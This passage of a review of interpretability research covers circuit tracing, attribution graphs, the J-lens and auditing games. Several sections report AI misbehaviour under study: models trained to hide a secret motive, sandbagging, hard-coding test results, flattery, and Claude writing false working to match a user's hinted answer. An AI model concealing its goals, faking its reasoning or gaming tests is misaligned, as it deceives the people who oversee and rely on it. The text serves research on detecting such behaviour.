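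The method also provides some evidence against superposition in MLP layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, notes that VPD, a version of parameter decomposition from Goodfire, finds fewer active pieces in these layers than there are neurons. If the layers held many more mechanisms than neurons, we would expect VPD to find more pieces than neurons. But the count would also be low if VPD missed rare mechanisms, so the evidence is only suggestive.

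Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream has a greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. This fits much of the evidence. In a typical transformer, the stream has several times fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, and it has to carry information for all the later layers. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read the neurons directly but would still need something like an autoencoder for the stream that connects them.

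### From named parts to an explanation

Cammarata's essay got an enthusiastic reception online, but several researchers were unimpressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

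Potts's criticism was fairer in October than it is now, because Goodfire's follow-up study and Shone and Dunlap's posts have since provided measurements. Hilton's estimate is harder to assess, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure what share of a network's workings people understand. It may still be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, since researchers could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still know very little about how the neurons together produce an answer.

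In the network that adds on a 113-hour clock, for example, a researcher could have labelled most of the neurons "frequency 14", "frequency 35" and so on, and been right almost every time, without discovering that the network adds angles. Nanda and colleagues discovered this by working out how the neurons combine.

Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* reviews studies of language models that found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in loops in activation space, and the years of history along a smooth curve. A neuron might respond to Friday and Saturday, which is easy to describe, but the order of the week appears only in the relationships among many such neurons. Cammarata acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

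testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but compares it with the field's original purpose, which was to explain harmful behaviour and perhaps anticipate it before anyone saw it happen. By that standard, the tests so far are quite limited. Tigges and colleagues used descriptions to predict when a neuron fires, and they took those descriptions from inputs that somebody had already collected. A harder test would give researchers the descriptions of a model's neurons and the connections between them, and ask what the model will do in a situation unlike any in the collection.

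## Tracing how a model computes an answer

Researchers trace circuits to find out how a model's parts together produce an answer. They choose one behaviour and try to establish which parts produce it, what each contributes and how they depend on one another.

### The steps of a circuit study

The best-known early example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023), which studied how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model almost always assigns a higher probability to "Mary", the indirect object, than to "John".

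A circuit study starts by fixing the behaviour, which means choosing a set of inputs and a number to explain. Wang and colleagues used many sentences of this form with different names, and measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one:

$$\Delta = \text{score(Mary)} - \text{score(John)}$$

The average $\Delta$ was 3.56. To find the components that matter, the researchers used a form of activation patching between each sentence and a version with unrelated names, then measured how much $\Delta$ changed.

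They then worked out what each important attention head does by examining where it attends and what it copies. In their account, some heads respond when a name appears for the second time, as "John" does. Other heads use this signal to keep later heads from attending to "John". The later heads, which they called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it into the output. The researchers tested this account by changing what one group of heads passes to another.

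Finally, they measured how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces. They kept 26 of the 144 heads and replaced the output of every other head with an average value. The difference in scores was then 3.10, or 87% of the original 3.56.

That percentage applies to one type of sentence and one way of neutralising the other heads. Much of the work was also manual. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, says that automated methods relied on either slow searches or inaccurate approximations. Its method therefore uses the gradients from ordinary training to learn which connections to keep.

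### What each kind of result proves

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers often draw conclusions that their experiments do not support. They propose five principles, which amount to the following questions:

| Question | How to answer it | The mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right kind of part to study? | Compare results for single neurons, groups and circuits | Assuming the model is organised at whatever level the method happened to work |
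| Does the model use this information? | Change the information and see whether later steps change | Treating a successful probe as proof of use |
| What does this part do? | Predict which later quantities will change, and which will not | Treating the effect of an ablation as a description of the part's job |
| How do the parts depend on one another? | Disturb them separately and together | Treating a list of parts as a mechanism |
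| What stays the same elsewhere? | Repeat the study on other inputs, training runs and models | Treating the details of one network as general |

Findings about how a model computes an answer can depend on how researchers measure. Activation patching, for instance, can give different results when researchers use a different altered input or score the effect differently.

Brain researchers distinguish between information that is present and information that is used. They can decode the category of a picture from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of these signals predict how the person will categorise the picture. Similarly, language models encode grammatical properties they do not need for their task.

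An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, whose singing is disrupted immediately when scientists temporarily silence one song region of the brain. If scientists destroy the same region permanently, the singing soon recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits that receive input from the region, which makes the region look more necessary than it is.

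In language models, ablation often understates a component's importance, because other components may take over its role. When Wang and colleagues switched off the name movers, $\Delta$ fell by only about 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. The amount of this self-repair varies between inputs.

Researchers may have to disturb several parts of a system at once to learn how they depend on one another. One team studied mice that had to remember a planned movement for a short time. When the team briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced the area in both halves, its activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Either half can therefore keep the plan and restore the other, which no experiment on one half alone could have shown.

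### When an intervention points to the wrong place

Changing an activation can change the output in the expected way even if the model does not normally use that activation. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) showed how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $(u, v)$. The number $u$ is $+1$ when the right answer is "Mary" and $-1$ when it is "John", but no later part of the model reads it. Later parts do read $v$, but it is always 0 on ordinary inputs. A researcher tests the diagonal direction, $d = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, by copying the activation's component along $d$ from a "John" run into a "Mary" run. The component changes from $1/\sqrt{2}$ to $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the activation becomes

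$$(1, 0) - \sqrt{2}\,d = (1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1)$$

The patch has moved $v$ away from 0, and the output may switch to "John". Although $u$ has no effect on the output and $v$ normally carries no information, the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model stores the name along the diagonal. Makelov and colleagues found misleading directions of this kind in language models, including in the indirect-object task. A researcher can guard against this mistake by patching $u$ and $v$ separately, but in a real model nobody knows in advance how to separate them.

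Locating a fact in a model is also a poor guide to changing it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) examined the method behind the edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The method's inventors had used a form of activation patching to locate facts in certain MLP layers, and then edited weights there. Across individual facts, Hase and colleagues found almost no relation between where patching located the information and where edits worked best. Makelov and colleagues offer a partial explanation: an edit can also work by using a normally inactive direction.

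Interventions are still useful, but these results mean that a researcher needs more than one successful intervention, preferably including some that could have shown the proposed mechanism to be wrong.

### Attribution graphs

The indirect-object circuit consists of attention heads. MLP layers are harder to include in a circuit. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that a feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own threshold, so a circuit that runs through MLP layers can become too large to understand. They explored a substitute called a transcoder, a wider layer that approximates an MLP layer's output with only a few units active at a time.

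Anthropic built on this idea in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. The researchers trained a replacement for all the MLP layers, with 30 million features in place of neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

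The replacement is imperfect. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the test cases, after the researchers had excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add fixed error terms that correct the replacement's mistakes, and copy the original model's attention patterns. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way.

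An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected replacement as it processes one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow from $s$ to $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection. The total input to a feature is the sum of the arrows that point to it, so a researcher can see how much each source contributed.

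Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

In the graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "Austin". Other arrows ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seemed to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step path in Claude itself. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This result is more convincing than an ablation that only made "Austin" less likely, because the proposed mechanism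 predicted which wrong answer would appear.

The method also revealed planning that was not visible in the text. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. The researchers then added features for a chosen word at that point in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems examined, either because Claude did not always plan or because the replacement had missed the relevant features.

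Across all the prompts they tried, the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter. The published examples are deliberately chosen successes, and even these explain only a small part of what the model was doing. There are also known gaps:

- The graphs show what information attention heads move, but not why the heads look where they do. In one example, this hid a central step in how Claude finds the opposite of "small".
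- The replacement may take a shorter route than the original. In one case, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other over several layers, but the graph compressed this process so much that it disappeared.
- When researchers make the same change in the replacement and in the original, the effects are fairly similar one layer later but diverge more and more in the layers after that.

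Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses. They found that its estimates of how strongly one feature influences another were a good but imperfect guide to what happened when they switched the first feature off, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several other groups have since built versions of the method, including tools for small open models.

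### How Claude added 36 and 59

When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the correct answer, 95. In its attribution graph, information about the two numbers follows separate paths:

| Stage | Path for the size of the sum | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Combine them | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | 6 plus 9 |
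| Describe the sum | It is near 92 | It ends in 5 |

The two descriptions are enough to find the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be wrong by up to 4 without affecting the result. The paths are not completely separate, and the model also makes a moderately precise estimate of the sum. Neither path uses the schoolbook method of carrying a 1.

The middle stage is necessary because of how features work. Before its threshold, a feature just adds up what it receives from each number, $f(a,b) = g(a) + k(b)$. It follows that

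$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature that was active whenever the sum was 5 would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then also be positive, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model avoids this problem by using features that act like entries in a memorised table, such as "6 plus 9", and combining them in a later step.

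Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by reversing the activation of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. Claude then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" produced 91, though by the same logic it should have been 92. The experiments therefore support the existence of two paths more strongly than any exact account of what the model uses instead when one is damaged.

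When asked how it got 95, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph for this longer conversation and found the same features as before. Claude's explanation describes how people add, which it could have learned from text written by people. It learned to do sums through separate adjustments to its weights, and nothing in training required its explanation to match how it calculates.

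A tester who saw only the answer "95" could not tell whether the model had carried a 1, memorised the sum or combined two partial results, and would have picked the wrong method by trusting the model's own explanation. Careful testing from outside might still have given some clues. If the model's estimate of the sum's size were sometimes too far off while the last digit stayed right, its wrong answers would tend to be off by exactly ten. That pattern would suggest that the model works out the last digit separately, but it would not show how.

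The graph also led to the discovery that the "6 plus 9" features were active in texts that contained no sums, such as astronomical tables and academic references, which a test of arithmetic would probably not have included. In one reference, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude was about to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

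Other researchers have described addition in language models differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that these models use the Clock method, which adds angles and which small networks use for modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features may be rougher and finer versions of that method. Researchers have therefore not settled which description of the mechanism is best, even for simple sums.

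More worryingly, a model can also write a false explanation by working backwards from an answer the user suggests. In another experiment, Claude had to calculate the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. Claude wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph indicated that it had divided 4 by 5 to find the intermediate result that would lead to the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's working changed to match. That test requires no access to the model's internals, so an alert tester could have caught this case. The graph added an account of how the false working came about, but it did not show why Claude relied on the hint.

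### The J-lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, most of the brain's work happens in specialised systems without our awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that many of these systems can use. The researchers looked for something that plays a similar role in Claude, but took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

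Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream after the last layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts, so it captures what an activation generally disposes the model to output and leaves out its effect in any one context. To read an activation $h_\ell$, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into a score for every word, as the model itself does after its last layer.

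The lens gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction in the stream. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations. It contains meaningful words only from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end.

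Some of the words appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in the order the calculation requires.

### Swapping unspoken words

As Anthropic points out in *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, such a list might just record work done elsewhere, as a scoreboard records a game. Editing a scoreboard does not change how the teams play. The researchers therefore exchanged the amounts of two words in the activations, left everything else alone and let the model continue:

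| Task | Words exchanged | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think of a sport, then name it | Soccer, Rugby | Soccer | Rugby |
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider, ant | 8 | 6 |
| Name the capital of France | France, China | Paris | Beijing |
| Name the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish, French | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Spanish, French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
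| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish, French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

These are clear examples, but the swaps often failed. Swapping the unspoken intermediate step in 50 questions produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A wider test used countries, months, animals and numbers, and applied the same swap to several questions about each. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised that to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

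Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" is expected to change the word Claude produces, because the researchers defined the directions by their effect on words. The spider example is better evidence, since "spider" is not the answer. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same layers. The difference supports the view that Claude first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

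The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than other activity that carries the same information. They identified Claude's representation of each intermediate step without using the J-lens, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part contained only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they prevented the change from spreading into the J-space.

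The Spanish passage shows that a model can contain information without using it for a given task. The J-lens found "Spanish" about equally often whether Claude had to name the language or just continue the text, but swapping it affected only the naming task. Claude also noticed a French sentence inserted into the passage just as reliably after the swap. A probe would have detected the language in every case without revealing which tasks depended on this copy of the information.

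Gurnee and colleagues concluded that Claude uses the J-space for flexible reasoning and for reporting its thoughts, but not for routine work such as writing fluently. To test this more broadly, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token in a range of layers. Accuracy fell almost to zero on multi-step questions but barely fell on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. It fell less on maths problems when Claude could write out its working, presumably because Claude no longer had to hold intermediate results internally.

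The division between flexible and routine work is not exact, however. Removing the J-space also made Claude much worse at translation and trivia questions, which are hardly more demanding than many multiple-choice questions. Most of the tasks it could still do well let it choose from given options or copy from a text, while those it did worse on required it to produce new words. The researchers tried to allow for this by leaving in place any word that Claude was about to output, but they accept that they still cannot predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space.

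The researchers also tested a prediction that could easily have failed. If Claude reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say if interrupted should change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone paused it mid-task, without training its behaviour on the task itself. In one test, the model had to report on work that included a fabricated software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect. Removing the J-lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22. In a second test, removing them reversed only part of the improvement.

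### Responses to the workspace claim

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they called the finding a landmark in consciousness research but described important differences from the brain. Information enters the human workspace either suddenly and completely or not at all, which the paper's first draft had not shown in Claude. The human workspace holds three or four items, compared with about 25 active words in the J-space. The brain sustains a thought through loops between regions, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token.

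The researchers responded with further experiments. In one, they gave Claude artificial mixtures of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about a third of the way through the model, the activations switched sharply to one country or the other. In another, Claude read lists of unrelated words, and only about six of them were in the J-space at a time, so many of the 25 active words probably describe the same few ideas. Dehaene and Naccache accept that these results point to a limited capacity, but think it is unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace.

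*J-Space* (2026), a sceptical post on Hugging Face, questions what is new, since Anthropic's attribution graphs had already revealed hidden reasoning steps and planned rhymes. The main addition is evidence that one small part of the activations carries this kind of reasoning for many tasks, while other tasks do not use it. Neel Nanda's contribution to the commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model, which makes them less likely to be peculiar to Claude.

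The J-lens remains a crude tool for explaining a computation. It lists single words, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions meant to manipulate a model) appears as two entries, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how Claude relates them. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. They also don't know what causes information to enter the J-space, and they warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer passes through the J-space.

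## Experiments that compare looking inside with testing from outside

A tool like the J-lens may reveal something real about a model and still be unnecessary if a tester could have learned the same thing by asking the model good questions. To compare the two approaches, researchers have to give them the same problem. They often use a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a hidden trait, so that they know the right answer.

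### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret motive and asked four teams to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model acquired the motive. Its training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models (programs that score a language model's answers during training). According to the paper, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. In a second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The teams therefore had to identify both the model's odd behavior and the reason for it.

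*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. The successful teams used sparse autoencoder features, searched the training documents and tried to trick the model into revealing what it knew. One trick was to make the model write the user's next message, because it had learned to keep its secret only in its own replies.

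We can't tell from the game whether examining internals made the difference, because the losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights. Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents so that they could repeat the game many times. The agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on text that lacked them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful autoencoder was essentially a complicated search engine for incriminating data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that, in practice, such data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

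Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore withheld the training data and gave agents a tool they had trained on generic text to translate activations into written descriptions. Agents with this tool found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs, while agents with other tools, including a sparse autoencoder trained on generic text, found it in fewer than 3%. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

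The difference is clear, although most runs still failed. A developer could run many agents, and if each has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent runs succeeds is

$$1 - 0.87^{20} \approx 94\%$$

But the developer would have to recognise the two or three right reports among more than 17 wrong ones. The tool mainly helped agents connect a habit they had already noticed to its cause. It did not help them find significantly more of the model's individual habits.

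Searching the training data could work even better. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with the complete training data did worse. They expected misalignment to come from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched there.

In another auditing game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. Sheshadri and colleagues report that here too, access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify these models.

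### Fifty-six models with secrets

One model with one motive is a small sample, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark of 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, either by having it imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour or, in a stronger version, by also penalising confessions.

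An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model through ordinary conversation, with at most one extra tool, then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated the investigation 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Needs access to internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue plain text, with many prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
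| Have it write the user's messages, with the same help | No | 53.2% |
| Write the start of its answer for it, with the same help | No | 51.6% |
| Read summaries of 50 automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steer its activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all test the model from outside. Their success depended on the helper model, since the same techniques did no better than plain conversation when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

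The results also depended on how a model had acquired its behaviour. The text-continuation tool succeeded in 87% and 83% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, but in an average of only about 31% on those trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about itself is presumably likely to write more of them. Among models with the weaker concealment training, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for document-trained models and made little difference for conversation-trained ones. Among models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered the rate by almost 4 points for both document-trained and conversation-trained models. For conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training, no tool of any kind improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

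Internal tools helped a great deal in some cases, though the averages don't show it. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. Through plain conversation, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders, it saw features related to AI governance, asked about policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in words, but in 15 with each of two outside tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No internal tool helped there, but when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

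Agents sometimes received good evidence and didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. Autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, yet agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to misalignment they did not have, and agents followed these false leads. The benchmark therefore measures a tool together with the agent using it, and a more capable agent might get more out of the same features.

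### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Auditors usually do not know what they are looking for. Detection is an easier problem, because the researcher knows the target and can collect labelled examples. A plain probe multiplies every number in an activation vector $x$ by a learned weight. A probe built on a sparse autoencoder can instead use a small set $S$ of features, with strengths $f_i$:

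$$\text{plain: } w\cdot x + c \qquad\qquad \text{autoencoder: } \sum_{i\in S} w_i f_i + c$$

The second kind of probe seemed likely to work better on unfamiliar data. Suppose most harmful requests in the training examples are also rude. A plain probe might learn to detect rudeness as well as harm, and then miss a polite request for a weapon. A probe limited to a feature for harmful requests should not make this mistake, provided the feature really represents harm.

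Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' messages that differed from the training examples. The autoencoder probes did worse than plain probes, which took little compute and worked very well. Because of this and similar work, the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at a 2025 machine learning conference, describes a wider test under difficult conditions, such as few training examples or wrong labels. Autoencoder probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In 2024, Anthropic researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that features had some advantages for detecting questions about biological weapons, but that plain activations were a strong baseline. One supposed advantage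 of features was that they can reveal misleading patterns in a dataset, but the 2025 study achieved similar results with simple methods.

Samuel Marks, who led the auditing game, thinks these experiments test a narrower claim than people assume, namely that classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few sensible concepts. He expects that even a perfect autoencoder, with a readable feature for everything in the activations, might not produce probes that generalise much better. For instance, harmful intent might depend slightly on hundreds of features, in which case a probe that uses all of them has an advantage.

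This is a good defence of autoencoders as a tool for understanding, but even if it is right, someone who has labelled examples and wants a detector should try a plain probe first. Both kinds of probe read activations, so the result does not favour testing from outside. It shows that people can detect something inside a model without being able to explain how the model represents or uses it. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) summarises more direct evidence on whether to look inside or test from outside. Probes caught attempts to bypass a model's safety rules reliably enough for practical use, at a tiny fraction of the cost of having another language model check the text.

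### Neurons as detectors and steering directions

Shone and Dunlap had found individual neurons easier to interpret than many researchers assumed. In November 2026, they tested whether this made neurons useful for safety. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open models based on the passages that activated them, automated descriptions of them, and the words that the J-lens associated with their output. This method needs no labelled examples and none of the extra training that probes and autoencoders require.

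The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Keyword search is a weak baseline, since a developer without labels can also ask a language model whether a passage is harmful. Neurons are probably most useful when labels are scarce and there is too much text to check with a second model.

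The fixed vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream can also be used to steer the model. Shone and Dunlap found that steering with such vectors changed behaviour about as well as trained methods. This is better evidence that they understood the neurons, because it tests what the neurons cause as well as when they are active.

They also compared each neuron in a retrained model with its counterpart in the original. Some of the retrained models had backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task, or had picked up traits from data that seemed unrelated to those traits. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, but it requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

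Shone and Dunlap also tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Developers usually judge these methods by how far the model's score falls on a benchmark of such knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining neurons helped show how. A benchmark score alone would not reveal this danger, which Nanda had warned about in connection with the Eiffel Tower edit.

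### Models that describe activations in words

Features and neurons come with short labels that somebody has to interpret. Some researchers have instead trained language models to describe activations in sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Training on more varied tasks consistently improved the results. In one test, they trained a model to play Taboo, in which it gives clues to a secret word without saying it. From the activations, the oracle correctly reported that the model was playing such a game and that the word was "tree".

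A correct answer does not prove that the oracle learned it from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined earlier methods of this kind with questions such as which currency a country uses. They used copies of one language model both to produce the activations and to describe them. As a control, they gave the same model the original text and no activations:

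| Model | Trained describer | Untrained describer | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

On average, the activations added nothing. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answers based on this reconstruction were about as accurate as the trained describer's on most kinds of question, so a describer could succeed by recovering the text and then using its own knowledge. In another test, they gave the describer knowledge that the other model lacked, and the describer often reported this knowledge as if it came from the activations. This could badly mislead an auditor, who might conclude, for example, that a model has the knowledge to make a poison when only the describer has it.

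Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool, the natural language autoencoder, has a built-in check, since a second model has to rebuild each activation from its description. With $V$ for the describer, $R$ for the second model and $h$ for the activation, the score is the share of the variation in activations that survives the round trip:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

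where $\bar h$ is the average activation. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summaries of text, and rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score does not guarantee that the descriptions are true, because the two models could develop a private code. The researchers looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

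The descriptions nevertheless contain many false statements. For example, one included the false claim that a text about Korean history mentioned a particular chronicle. Statements about the general subject were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable. But the researchers could check only statements about the text. Statements about the model's thinking can't be checked this way, and they may be wrong just as often.

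The researchers can still test whether a description predicts the effect of an intervention. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers edited these descriptions to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations at one token. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. This is fairly persuasive because the edit did not mention any particular answer. However, small changes to the prompt could alter Claude's behaviour in this test.

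They used a similar approach for evaluation awareness. When they rewrote test questions to sound more like real requests, the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested as often as before or less often in all eleven tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The measure can also miss obvious cases. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than Claude openly stated it, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

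Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the describer "fundamentally a black box". Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence in a description. Descriptions also cannot show how a model combines information across layers or which algorithm it follows, so they fall well short of a mechanism. A description can still meet a weaker standard of understanding if it leads to correct predictions about the model, as it did in the experiment with odd and even numbers. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to find a hidden motive and can confirm it in another way.

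### What a fair comparison requires

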